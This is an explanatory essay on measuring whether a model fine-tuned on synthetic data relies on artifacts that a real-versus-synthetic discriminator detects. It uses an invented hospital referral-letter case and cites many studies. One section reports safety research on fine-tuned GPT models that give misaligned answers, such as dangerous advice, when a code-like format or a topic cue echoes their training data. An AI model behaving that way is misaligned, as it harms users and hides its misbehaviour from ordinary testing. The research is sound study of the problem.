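# Testing whether a fine-tuned model relies on the artifacts a real-versus-synthetic classifier found

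## The two models, and what it means to rely on an artifact

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on examples of a particular task. For expert tasks, the main obstacle is usually getting enough examples. For instance, a hospital might want a model to sort referral letters, which doctors write to send patients to specialists, into urgent and routine. It would need many real letters, each graded by a qualified person, but confidentiality rules make most such letters unavailable. One solution is to have a large language model (LLM) write both the letters and their grades, and to fine-tune on those.

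The *generator* writes the synthetic letters. The *fine-tuned model* learns from them and then makes the expert judgment. It ultimately has to get the *real expert case* right, meaning a case from actual practice with a judgment by a qualified person. To find out how far the synthetic letters differ from real ones, a developer can train another classifier, the *discriminator*, on a mixture of the two, solely to tell synthetic from real. If the discriminator succeeds, the synthetic letters probably contain *artifacts*, which are features more common in synthetic than in real examples because of how the generator produced them.

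The discriminator learned to tell the two sets of letters apart, but the fine-tuned model played no part in that result. Finding out whether the fine-tuned model's grading depends on those artifacts takes a further step.

How much the discriminator helps with that step depends on what it outputs. At the least, it gives each example a score, say 0.97 for a letter that is almost certainly synthetic. A developer can sort the letters by score but can't tell from the score what made a letter look synthetic. A simple discriminator also provides a list of named features. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a logistic regression (a classifier that adds up weighted features) on 27 surface measurements of scientific texts, such as sentence length and the rates of punctuation and line breaks. They could then see how well each measurement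 alone separated human from machine writing.

A neural network that works on the text directly has no such list. One can instead compute *attributions*, which score how much each part of a given letter contributed to the label "synthetic". One can also examine the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes from a text before producing an answer. Treated as points in a space, the activations for real and synthetic letters may form two clouds, and the direction from one cloud to the other represents "looks synthetic" inside the discriminator. The fine-tuned model is a different network with different activations, so this direction does not automatically carry over. A named feature is the most convenient because a person can add it to a letter or remove it.

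### How generated writing differs from real writing

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) compared social media posts by people with posts by GPT-4. For each pair, GPT-4 was given the human post and a label for it, such as "positive" or "fun", and asked to write a similar post with the same label. Even with the human post in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote more formally and used more metaphor. The paper also mapped how the parts of longer documents relate to one another (one passage gives background, another evaluates). It found that these patterns vary a good deal between kinds of document when people write them, but stay much the same when a machine does.

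GPT-4 is an old model, but differences still appear in later work, including work on clinical text. Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Clinical*, had two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, write mental-health records, including referral letters. Some of the letters explain to the receiving psychiatric team what a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor is for, which is information that belongs in a textbook. Llama's records are also vague where a clinician would be specific. They mention "antipsychotics" without naming the drug, and base a diagnosis on "laboratory tests" without giving the results. This evidence is limited because it is the expert opinion of one co-author, a professor of mental health nursing, who read a sample without real letters for comparison. *Systematic Evaluation*, a larger study, does compare synthetic notes with human originals.

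In that study, *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), the rephrased notes were shorter than the originals, had longer sentences, and used general terms in place of some anatomical and specialist ones.

A discriminator may also learn differences in how people collected or stored the two sets, which have nothing to do with the generator. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found that image datasets commonly stored real photographs as compressed JPEG files and generated pictures as uncompressed PNG files. One detector trained on such data recognised 80.45% of real photographs when they were uncompressed and 94.84% after light JPEG compression.

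### An invented example

Here is an invented case with round numbers. A generator has written 1,000 referral letters, 500 urgent and 500 routine. A certain stock phrase, something like "I would be grateful for your prompt attention to this matter", appears in 400 of the urgent letters and 100 of the routine ones, but in only 2% of real letters. The generator also likes to set its letters out under numbered headings. It does so in 98% of letters of either grade, and real doctors do so in 5%. (Stock phrases are a plausible thing to invent: *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that LLMs lean on them more than human writers do.)

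| Feature | Urgent synthetic letters (of 500) | Routine synthetic letters (of 500) | Real letters | Accuracy in telling the source | Accuracy in telling the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 400 | 100 | 2% | 74% | 80% |
| Numbered layout | 490 | 490 | 5% | 96.5% | 50% |

The two accuracy columns follow from the counts. If a discriminator sees equal numbers of real and synthetic letters and calls a letter synthetic whenever it has the numbered layout, it correctly classifies 98% of the synthetic letters and 95% of the real ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.5%. If it uses the phrase instead, it correctly classifies only half of the synthetic letters and 98% of the real ones, for an overall accuracy of 74%. Within the synthetic set, the layout is equally common in urgent and routine letters, so using it to predict the grade gives 50% accuracy. A rule that grades a letter urgent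 when it contains the phrase gets 400 urgent and 400 routine letters right, which is 80% of the set.

So the discriminator's best feature is the one least useful for the grade. Suppose there are 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic letters, and the two features occur independently within each set. About 10 synthetic and 19 real letters have the phrase but not the layout, so the best guess for these is still "real". Another 490 synthetic and 49 real letters have the layout but not the phrase, so the best guess for these is still "synthetic". Adding the phrase to the layout therefore never changes the discriminator's prediction, and accuracy stays at exactly 96.5%. A developer who asked for the shortest list of features that reaches this accuracy would get one without the phrase.

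### Reliance as an average effect

*Reliance* is the change in the fine-tuned model's output when the artifact changes and everything else in the case stays fixed. As an average over many letters:

reliance = E[ f(letter with the artifact) − f(same letter without it) ]

Here f is the model's output, such as the probability it gives to "urgent", and E is the average. If adding the phrase to letters without changing their clinical content raises that probability by 0.25 on average, the reliance is 0.25.

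Reliance has to be measured by comparing the model's grade for each letter with its grade for an altered copy of the same letter, and good copies take skill to make. Comparing letters that contain the phrase with different letters that lack it can mislead. For example, a fine-tuned model might grade all 1,000 synthetic letters correctly from the clinical facts and give identical grades with the phrase removed. Its reliance on the phrase would be zero. Yet it could still grade as urgent 400 of the 500 letters that contain the phrase and only 100 of the 500 that lack it. Someone who compared only those rates, 80% and 20%, might conclude that the phrase drives the grades, when the whole 60-point gap exists because urgent letters happen to contain the phrase more often.

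The figure also depends on which letters are averaged. A model may rely on the phrase only when the clinical facts are ambiguous, in which case a collection with many borderline letters will give a larger figure. For the hospital, the relevant collection is the real letters it receives.

### Present, usable, used

An artifact can be in the data without the model relying on it. Reliance requires that the model could use the artifact at all, a condition people seldom state. If the developer cuts every letter off after 300 words and the stock phrase always comes later, in the closing line, the fine-tuned model never receives the phrase and cannot rely on it, even if the phrase clearly distinguishes synthetic letters from real ones in the full text.

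Voznyuk and Grabovoy provide separate evidence for all three claims. They study detectors of machine-written text rather than models that make expert judgments, and their cue comes from how the documents were collected. They establish that the cue is present in two of their benchmarks. Every human-written abstract in these benchmarks contains a double space, because whoever assembled the data kept the line wrapping of the source files, while only about 2% of the machine-written abstracts contain one. In one of the two benchmarks, a rule that only checks for a double space is 99% accurate.

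Whether a model can use the cue depends on its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The language model DeBERTa-v3 has a tokenizer that discards line breaks and merges repeated spaces, so the model gets the same input with or without the cue. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces. After fine-tuning on the same three sets of abstracts, RoBERTa scored between 0.995 and 0.997 on macro-F1, an accuracy-like measure on which 1 is perfect, and DeBERTa scored between 0.687 and 0.773.

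For actual use, Voznyuk and Grabovoy took machine-written abstracts, gave them human-style line breaks and punctuation marks without changing a word, and recorded how far the "machine" score of three public detectors fell. From this they subtracted the fall after a placebo edit, which reformatted the text in the machine style. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of the detector released with a dataset called HC3 fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on average. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector moved by 0.12 to 0.14, and RADAR, a detector whose training pitted it against a paraphrasing model, hardly moved. The cue was equally present for all of them. (The paper's abstract presents the 20 to 27% as a share of decisions reversed. In the body it is the average fall in score, and the share reversed is 42 to 58%, counted only among abstracts that the detector had originally got right.)

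The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to a model that grades letters, because a detector is built to find signs of machine authorship, while a grader has clinical content to use. The variation still matters for graders, though. Three models given the same cue can range from relying on it heavily to not relying on it at all, so a developer cannot tell from the cue's presence alone how heavily the hospital's model relies on it.

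### Two kinds of artifact and their risks

The stock phrase is a *label-linked artifact* because it predicts the correct grade within the synthetic set. The numbered layout is a *source-marking artifact*, which shows that a letter is synthetic but carries no information about its grade. The two kinds of artifact can do harm in different ways.

A label-linked artifact can teach the model a wrong cue for the answer, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, reviewed it for the models of that time, mostly with fewer than a billion parameters. When models had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither, they tended to answer "contradiction" whenever they met a word like "never" or "no". Other shortcuts involved the overlap of words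 between two texts, the position of the answer in a passage, or style. Ordinary testing missed these shortcuts because developers drew the test examples from the same collection as the training examples, so the shortcuts worked equally well on both. Du and colleagues add that standard training favours simple features and that models pick them up early, which matters here because a fixed phrase is a very simple feature.

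The problem has continued since those benchmarks. In 2026, Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa detectors to near-perfect scores, but the detectors dropped to 0.333 on four benchmarks without the line-break difference, which is the score a detector gets by giving every text the same answer. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so the result is better evidence about the data than about what a current LLM would do with it.

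In the invented case, suppose a grader has learned only the phrase. It scores 80% on synthetic letters. Suppose also that half of the real letters are urgent and that the phrase is unrelated to urgency in them. The grader then flags 10 of 500 urgent real letters. It labels nearly every real letter routine, which is the dangerous kind of error for a hospital.

A generator probably ties a phrase to a grade because of the prompt. When a developer asks for "an urgent referral letter", the instruction affects more than the clinical facts. Sharoff and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied only the patient's ethnicity in otherwise identical stories. Llama's texts mentioned marijuana 25 times for White British patients and 1,189 times for Afro-Caribbean ones, a far larger gap than the two-to-one ratio of stories would produce. Das and colleagues report a milder case that does involve the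 label. When asked for "fun" posts, GPT-4 put in more joy, while people put in more irony. A classifier trained on the GPT-4 posts could learn to treat joy as the sign of fun.

Das and colleagues then trained classifiers on the synthetic posts and tested them on human ones. These classifiers scored up to 0.2 lower in F1, depending on the label, than classifiers trained on human posts. The loss tended to be larger for labels where human and machine texts differed more in joy, metaphor, sadness or neutral tone (correlations of 0.75 to 0.81). This is consistent with artifacts causing the loss, but the correlations cover only a handful of labels, and nobody altered the joy in a post to see how the classifier's output would change. The team calls for a larger study.

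When an artifact marks the source of a text, the fine-tuned model may learn a skill that works only on text that looks synthetic. Only 20 of the 1,000 training letters lack the numbered layout, so the model gets almost no practice without it. It may learn sound clinical rules but learn to apply them to whatever text appears under heading 3. If it grades numbered letters with 95% accuracy and guesses on the rest, it will score about 94% on fresh synthetic letters but about 52% on real ones, 95% of which have no numbered headings. Tests on the usual kind of synthetic letter would not reveal the problem, and there are formal proofs that performance on synthetic data cannot establish performance on real data.

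Some evidence suggests that training on synthetic text leaves a trace of this kind. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell from a classifier's responses whether its training data included synthetic text. ("Artifact" in their title means a finished product, such as a classifier or a chart.) They hypothesized that, compared with a classifier trained only on real text, one trained on any synthetic text would be more confident on synthetic inputs and less confident on real ones. They sent each classifier 200 queries and compared its average performance, such as its confidence in the right answer, with a threshold set using classifiers whose training source was known. The audit was correct 86.8% of the time on average across sentiment, topic and spam tasks. Something about the source of the training text evidently affects how these classifiers behave, but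 this kind of audit doesn't show which feature is responsible or whether that feature also predicted the label.

Reliance on source-marking artifacts can also be missed if it is defined as the average change in the model's output. Suppose numbered headings make the model's predictions more confident. With them, it gives urgent letters a 0.9 probability of being urgent and routine letters 0.1; without them, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Adding the headings then raises the output by 0.3 for urgent letters and lowers it by 0.3 for routine ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the average change is zero, and a developer who looked only at that average would conclude that the layout is harmless. The developer can avoid this error by averaging urgent and routine letters separately, or by using the probability that the model gives to the correct grade as the output, which the headings raise by 0.3 in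 both groups.

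## First view: the discriminator's success is reason enough to presume reliance

On one view, if a classifier can tell the generator's letters from real ones, a grader trained on those letters has probably learned some of the difference, and the developer should presume so until a test shows otherwise. In the invented case, the discriminator's 96.5% accuracy would be reason enough not to use the grader in the hospital for now.

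A developer who doesn't know which artifact the grader uses, if any, still has grounds to distrust it. The grader was trained only on synthetic letters, so it saw the common artifacts hundreds of times. A feature that a discriminator finds easily is often simple, and training favours simple features. Because the training set contained no real letters, nothing in it would have corrected the grader for relying on a cue that fails on them, and a test on fresh synthetic letters wouldn't reveal the problem.

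Researchers have found support for each of these steps. They have not endorsed the extreme form of the view, that a successful discriminator proves reliance, and some of their results count against it.

### When real and synthetic cases do not overlap

The strongest support for this view is mathematical. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) consider a classifier trained only on synthetic cases to choose between two labels, such as urgent and routine for letters. They assume that a given letter has the same chance of being urgent whether a doctor or a generator wrote it. Any failure on real letters must then come from which letters the generator writes, not from how they are labeled.

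Suppose the generator can write every kind of letter that doctors write, even if it writes some kinds rarely. In the invented case, letters without numbered headings make up 95% of real letters and 2% of synthetic ones, so a mistake on such letters counts 47.5 times as heavily at the hospital as in a synthetic test. Odunlami and colleagues prove that as long as such ratios have an upper limit, the guarantee for ordinary training carries over up to a constant factor. This means that the upper bound on the classifier's avoidable error on real cases falls as the synthetic training set grows, down to a floor set by how well the model can fit the task. The developer's remedy is to generate more letters. A set of 100,000 would include about 2,000 without numbered headings, which may be plenty to learn from.

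Now suppose that there is no overlap, and the generator never produces a letter of the kind that doctors write. This is exactly the situation in which a perfect discriminator exists, and the proof is short. If the two distributions share no mass, some collection of possible letters includes all the real ones and none of the synthetic ones, and a discriminator that calls a letter real when it belongs to that collection never errs. Conversely, if some discriminator never errs, the letters that it calls real form such a collection. ("Never" covers every letter that either source could produce, so no finite test can confirm it.)

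Suppose no letter could be written by both the generator and a doctor. Grader A gives every letter the grade most likely to be correct. Grader B agrees with A on every letter the generator could write and gives the opposite grade to every letter a doctor could write. Any score computed from synthetic letters is then the same for both graders, even with an unlimited supply of those letters. But B is wrong about every real letter that A grades correctly, which is all of them if the clinical facts always settle the grade. The proof needs a model flexible enough to represent B or come very close to it.

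Grader B in effect contains a discriminator, because it must identify a letter's source before it can reverse the grade. The proof therefore describes an extreme case of reliance on artifacts that mark a letter's source, and shows that synthetic test scores could never reveal that reliance.

Making the synthetic letters look more realistic doesn't necessarily help. Odunlami and colleagues point out that two distributions can have no cases in common and still be arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the synthetic cases would have to move to match the real ones. If every real letter had two spaces after each full stop and every synthetic letter had one, a reader would hardly notice, but no letter could come from both sources, so grader B would remain possible.

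To rule B out, one has to assume something about the model. Odunlami and colleagues assume that its output can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, and that the true odds of urgency obey a similar limit. Every synthetic letter *x* that the model grades correctly then guarantees correct grades for all letters within a distance of

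r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L, |f\*(x)| / L\* )

Here f(x) is the model's score for the letter, positive for urgent and negative for routine, and L is the fastest rate at which that score can change. f\* and L\* are the same quantities for the true odds. The more confident a correct grade is, the larger its radius. The model's avoidable error on real letters is at most the share of them that lie outside every such radius, even when a perfect discriminator exists. This bound is difficult to use because it requires a meaningful distance between letters and a reasonably small L, and a developer will seldom have either for a large language model.

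Odunlami and colleagues found that a discriminator could separate real photographs from generated pictures almost perfectly, although many of the generated ones looked like photographs. The real set was 10,400 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 1,300 of each of four big cats and four bears. A vision-language model captioned every photograph, and image generators drew new pictures from the captions, so that the content would match and only the source would differ. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each remade the full set, and HunyuanImage 3.0, which needed much more computing power, made 1,000 pictures, for a total of 32,200 generated pictures.

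The team also deliberately built a version of grader B by training classifiers on generated images with the right labels and real photographs with the wrong ones. Error was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. If the two sets had overlapped much, the right and wrong labels would have conflicted on the same kinds of image, and no classifier could have learned both. The result is therefore further evidence of separation. It is weaker evidence of reliance, because the network learned to reverse its answers on real photographs from being shown reversed labels, and nobody fine-tuning a referral grader would train it that way.

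### Losing a guarantee

There is an older body of theory that gives the discriminator a formal role. Research on domain adaptation studies models that learn from one kind of data and then work on another. Its standard result, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, is an upper limit on the error in the new setting:

error on real cases ≤ error on synthetic cases + gap between the two sets + error that no single classifier could avoid on both

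The gap term compares how often pairs of classifiers disagree on synthetic cases with how often they disagree on real ones, which is closely related to how well a discriminator of a similar kind can tell the sets apart. When the labels are sound, a simpler version drops the last term and sets the gap to twice the best discriminator's accuracy minus one. In the invented case, the gap is 2 × 0.965 − 1 = 0.93, so a grader with 6% error on synthetic letters is guaranteed only to have at most 99% error on real ones. The grader that depends on numbered headings, with its 48% error on real letters, satisfies this limit, as does a grader with 6% error on both kinds. The first view is right that a good discriminator removes the assurance of safety, but the discriminator's accuracy doesn't show which of these two graders the hospital has. The developer also can't solve the problem simply by giving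 more weight to the synthetic letters that most resemble real ones. Odunlami and colleagues note in their review of this literature that such reweighting fails when the generator never produces some of the cases that occur in practice.

### When real and synthetic cases are mixed

So far, source-marking artifacts could not help a grader during training, because every training letter came from the same source. They can help if the developer adds synthetic cases to a set of real ones. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, studied this practice in image recognition, where developers use synthetic pictures to fill in combinations that real data lacks.

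Their example is a collection of bird photographs in which landbirds mostly appear on land and waterbirds mostly on water. A model trained on it may learn to judge the bird by the background. The obvious fix is to generate landbirds on water and waterbirds on land until the backgrounds balance. With invented counts, the result might look like this:

| Source and background | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
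|---|---|---|
| Real, on land | 950 | 50 |
| Real, on water | 50 | 950 |
| Synthetic, on land | 0 | 900 |
| Synthetic, on water | 900 | 0 |

Each background now has 950 birds of each kind, so the background alone doesn't predict the kind of bird. But a model that can recognise synthetic pictures can use the background for real pictures and reverse the rule for synthetic ones. It would get 3,700 of the 3,800 pictures right without using the birds themselves.

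Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of synthetic pictures avoids this completely. Let Y be the class, B the background and G the source. If the real set is biased in the way described, then P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y) whatever synthetic data is added, so background and source together always carry some information about the class. This is because adding synthetic pictures doesn't change the real ones. If the combination were uninformative, real pictures on land would make up the same share of landbirds as of waterbirds, and so would real pictures on water. The ratio of land to water among real pictures would then be the same for both kinds of bird, which contradicts the bias the developer set out to fix.

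A simpler version of this could happen at a hospital that has 900 real routine letters and only 100 real urgent ones, and adds 800 synthetic urgent letters to make up the difference. If the layout is as common as before, a rule that grades a letter urgent whenever it has numbered headings gets 91% of the combined training set right. That makes the layout an excellent shortcut, although it was useless for grading in the purely synthetic set.

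The theorem concerns the statistics of the training set, so it doesn't show whether a model will exploit the combination. Qraitem and colleagues tested this indirectly by training on balanced synthetic images first and real images afterwards, so that the model never trained on both sources at once. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model did worst. On a dataset of dogs and birds, it was 30.6% after training on real images alone, 59.5% after training on a single mixed set in which synthetic images filled the gaps, and 72.6% after training on the two sources in separate stages. Across three datasets, separate stages improved on earlier methods by up to 20%.

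They attribute the gain to keeping the sources apart, but one of their own comparisons complicates this. When they reversed the order, training on real images first and synthetic images second, worst-group accuracy was 59.6%, practically the same as for mixing, even though the sources were just as separate. Finishing on real images evidently matters a great deal, and it could account for much of the improvement whether or not the mixed models had been using artifacts that distinguish the sources.

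These experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, but the concern is still current in medical imaging. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) suggests that classifiers may learn "source-specific signals instead of tumour-relevant features" from generated scans, and that the risk grows with the proportion of synthetic images. The paper offers this to explain why synthetic scans made classification worse in some cases, but it includes no test that isolates the signals.

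For a grader trained only on synthetic letters, the theorem has nothing to add, because the source is the same for every training case.

### Behaviour that depends on the form of the input

A model that learned from synthetic text may still behave differently on synthetic and real inputs, and there is direct evidence that some do. Wu and colleagues' audits use this difference to detect synthetic training data from a classifier's responses. When a classifier had learned from synthetic text alone, the audits caught it 88.2% of the time with synthetic queries and 93.2% of the time with real ones. When the training set could also contain real text, synthetic queries still worked 86.8% of the time, but real queries worked only 67.5% of the time. These classifiers were much harder to tell from normal ones when they read real text, but they remained unusually confident on synthetic text.

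Exaggerated class differences, rather than artifacts, could also explain that confidence. Wu and colleagues observe that synthetic texts of different classes are further apart than real ones, because the generator writes each text to fit a given label. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports something similar for a specialised image task, in which classifiers found a larger share of the trauma cases in synthetic images than in matched real ones. Training on such clear-cut examples might make a classifier overconfident about exaggerated but genuine signs of the class. Wu and colleagues also chose their generation prompts so that classifiers trained on synthetic text would do about as well on real test data as classifiers trained on real text. Their audits mostly succeeded anyway, so training on synthetic text can leave a detectable trace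 without much loss of accuracy. Their classifiers were all small models, BERT and DistilBERT.

For larger models, the best evidence comes from safety research. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. Models trained only on such examples tend to misbehave well beyond coding, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. Mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the training data appeared to prevent this. On a set of general questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code.

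Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions, which had nothing to do with code, but told the models to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples. When only 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. A surface feature of the training examples was enough to bring back behaviour that had almost never appeared in tests without that feature.

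The same happened when the data differed by topic. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. It then gave misaligned answers 0% of the time to a question about boredom on a road trip and 8.7% of the time to the same question about a fishing trip.

A control in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) helps rule out the possibility that such cues provoke misaligned answers regardless of training. The cues resembled a prompt used while training a model on risky advice. Before that training, the model gave misaligned answers at the same rate with and without the cues, between 0 and 2% depending on the questions. After the training, every cue raised that rate.

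This is close to the worry about the numbered layout, that the grader applies what it learned only when the letter looks like its training letters. There is evidence that current commercial models pick up such links by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and found unintended behaviours such as rejecting true facts when a question came in a particular format. They attribute these behaviours to developers assembling training data from separate datasets, each with its own incidental formatting.

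But that result seems to depend largely on the contrast between formats. A model trained on insecure code alone misbehaves across many unrelated prompts, and the misbehaviour narrows to code-like prompts when the developer adds helpful conversations in another format. The extra data encourages the model to distinguish the two formats. Fine-tuning a grader only on synthetic letters doesn't encourage it to distinguish them from real ones, so its grading skill might spread to real letters just as the misbehaviour spreads to ordinary questions.

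Training in separate stages doesn't reliably remove the contrast, though the bird photographs gave some reason to hope it would. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, and code-like prompts still brought back the misaligned answers.

Fine-tuned behaviour can also spread too far. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models fine-tuned only on examples that were appropriate in their own context then behaved the same way in contexts where it was wrong. On questions of gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. We therefore can't assume that a skill learned on synthetic letters stays confined to them, though for a grader it is good if the skill spreads, provided that it is clinical.

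### How often ordinary training goes wrong

Odunlami and colleagues concede that models like their worst case, the deliberately reversed classifier, "would almost certainly never arise during a normal training run". To see what ordinary training does, they trained 90 networks from 14 architecture families on synthetic images alone and tested them on both synthetic and real images. For each generator, networks with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a linear fit on synthetic error explained 92% of the variation in real error (r² = 0.92). Grader B would fall far from any such line. Because the discriminator had separated the two sets of images almost perfectly, these results are strong evidence against treating separation as proof of failure.

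The correlation is weaker evidence against reliance because it describes how the networks rank. It would be just as high if every network lost the same 30 percentage points on real images. For a given generator, all 90 networks learned from the same data, so an artifact that reduced their accuracy on real images equally would not change the correlation.

Results in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) suggest that losses of this size are real. A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 73.0% on a real test set after training on real ImageNet photographs. After training on images from Qwen, it scored 97.9% on synthetic test images and 9.9% on the real ones. With the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 79.6% and 45.5%. Across the 13 generators tested, the two accuracies correlate at about −0.45. Synthetic test scores might therefore mislead a developer choosing among generators, though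 they can give some guidance in choosing among network designs for one synthetic dataset. The accuracies don't show what caused the losses. The paper suggests that classes are too easy to tell apart in generated images, and a lack of variety could have a similar effect without any single artifact that a developer could name.

In a simulation by Odunlami and colleagues, the effect of a difference between real and synthetic data on error depended on the direction of the difference. They started with identical distributions of real and synthetic points on a plane, then moved the synthetic points away in steps. When the synthetic points moved across the line dividing the two labels, one label disappeared from the training data and error on real points rose steeply towards the level of guessing. When they moved along that line, a typical network still did better than guessing even after the two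 sets had separated completely. At the end of both moves, a discriminator could tell real from synthetic points perfectly. Results varied widely between training runs in both cases, and at one distance the best runs were as good as possible while the worst were no better than chance.

Even a strong spurious link between a feature and the answer doesn't always hurt performance. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such links in either 10% or 90% of the training examples for mathematics, instruction-following and question-answering tasks. They compared three fine-tuning methods and found that performance got worse "often but not always" at 90%. This is a reasonable basis for suspecting a particular model, but not enough to reach a conclusion about it.

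### What separability licenses

A more basic problem with using the discriminator's success as evidence is that discriminators nearly always succeed. In *GenSyn10* (2026), every classifier tested distinguished real from synthetic images with more than 97% accuracy when trained on images from the same generators, and most exceeded 99%. If discriminators do this well on almost any synthetic dataset, their success is little help in telling which graders rely on artifacts.

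Suppose that 30% of graders trained on synthetic letters rely heavily on an artifact, and that a discriminator exceeds 95% accuracy for 99% of those graders and 97% of the rest. Learning that it exceeded 95% raises the probability of heavy reliance from 30% to 30.4%. A defender of the first view can answer that 30% was already bad enough. That is a fair reply, and I think the view is strongest as a rule about who has the burden of proof. Missing urgent patients is much worse than delaying software, so the developer should have to show that the grader works on real letters. The discriminator's score adds little to that argument, which would hold for any grader trained on synthetic data.

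The score does establish that synthetic test results need outside confirmation. Odunlami and colleagues likewise call for rigorous validation on real data. If the discriminator also supplies named features, the developer gets a list of features the model might rely on and can investigate them. The list may depend heavily on the generator. The discriminators in *GenSyn10* all became less accurate on images from a generator they hadn't trained on, so they had partly learned features specific to particular generators.

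The discriminator's score doesn't show how much the grader relies on a feature, or even which feature deserves attention first. This matters most when a developer tries to clean up the data. Removing the numbered headings from the invented letters would lower the score from 96.5% to 74%. That would look like progress even though the stock phrase would still predict the grade of 80% of the training letters.

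## Second view: change the artifact and see whether the output changes

A model relies on an artifact if its output changes when only the artifact changes, so the most direct test is to change the artifact and compare the outputs. On the second view, nothing else counts as evidence of reliance, and the discriminator is useful only for suggesting which features to change.

The argument for such a strict standard is that two graders can agree on every letter in a collection and still work differently. Suppose every urgent letter contains the stock phrase and no routine letter does. A grader that reads the clinical facts and one that only looks for the phrase will give the same grades, and collecting more letters of the same kind will never distinguish them. Deleting the phrase from an urgent letter will, because only the grader that looks for the phrase will change its answer.

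Each letter exists in only one version, so someone has to write the other version and may change more than the phrase.

### The procedure

A rewrite that is meant to change one feature and nothing else is a *counterfactual edit*. To test for reliance on the stock phrase, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a feature that the discriminator uses and that a person can describe well enough to edit.
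2. Remove it from synthetic letters that have it, and insert it into real letters that lack it.
3. Check that the discriminator's score moves in the expected direction, and that an expert who grades both versions blind gives them the same grade.
4. Run the grader on both versions of every letter and average the differences.
5. Repeat all this with an edit of the same size to an irrelevant feature, such as a polite closing sentence that is equally common in real and synthetic letters.

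Editing in both directions is useful because the grader may respond to the phrase differently in synthetic and real letters. Removing the phrase from synthetic letters tests the grader on text like its training data, and inserting it into real letters tests the grader on the kind of text the hospital receives.

The developer should check the discriminator's score rather than its verdict. In the invented case, a letter with neither the numbered layout nor the phrase has about a 1% chance of being synthetic (10 letters out of 941), while a letter with only the phrase has about a 34% chance (10 out of 29). The verdict is "real" both times, so a developer who added the phrase and looked only at the verdicts would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

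If the expert's grade changes too, the edit has altered the case itself, and the grader may be right to change its answer. The irrelevant edit is needed because a grader may react to any change at all. If any extra closing sentence raises the share of urgent grades by 4 points, the developer should subtract those 4 points from the effect of the phrase. Voznyuk and Grabovoy similarly subtracted the effect of their placebo edit.

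People made counterfactual edits by hand before LLMs could make them. Around 2020, researchers in language processing began to publish counterfactually revised datasets, in which annotators rewrote existing texts just enough to change the correct answer, and contrast sets, in which experts did much the same to test examples. For example, a film review that praised the acting might be changed to criticise it. The model's answer should then change too, but a model that had learned a shortcut would often keep its original answer. A test for reliance on an artifact instead uses edits that don't change the correct answer, so the model's answer should stay the same.

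### Why one rewrite is not enough

A developer can insert or delete a fixed phrase with a text search. Other artifacts, such as a formal tone or the habit of writing "antipsychotics" without naming the drug, are spread through the whole letter. An LLM can rewrite a letter to change these, but it tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction for this in *RATE*. They designed it for reward models, which score an LLM's answers so that developers can train the LLM towards better ones, but the calculation works for any model that takes in text and returns a number, including a grader.

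Let f(x) be the grader's output for letter x, and let Re(x, 1) and Re(x, 0) be the letter after an LLM has rewritten it to have or to lack the feature, with instructions to change nothing else. The naive estimate involves no rewriting:

naive = average f(x) over letters with the feature − average f(x) over letters without it

This is the comparison that gave a misleading 60-point gap in the first section. The single-rewrite estimate compares each letter with its own rewrite:

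- letter with the feature: f(x) − f(Re(x, 0))
- letter without the feature: f(Re(x, 1)) − f(x)

The double-rewrite estimate, which is RATE itself, replaces the original letter with a letter that the LLM has rewritten twice, there and back:

- letter with the feature: f(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − f(Re(x, 0))
- letter without the feature: f(Re(x, 1)) − f(Re(Re(x, 1), 0))

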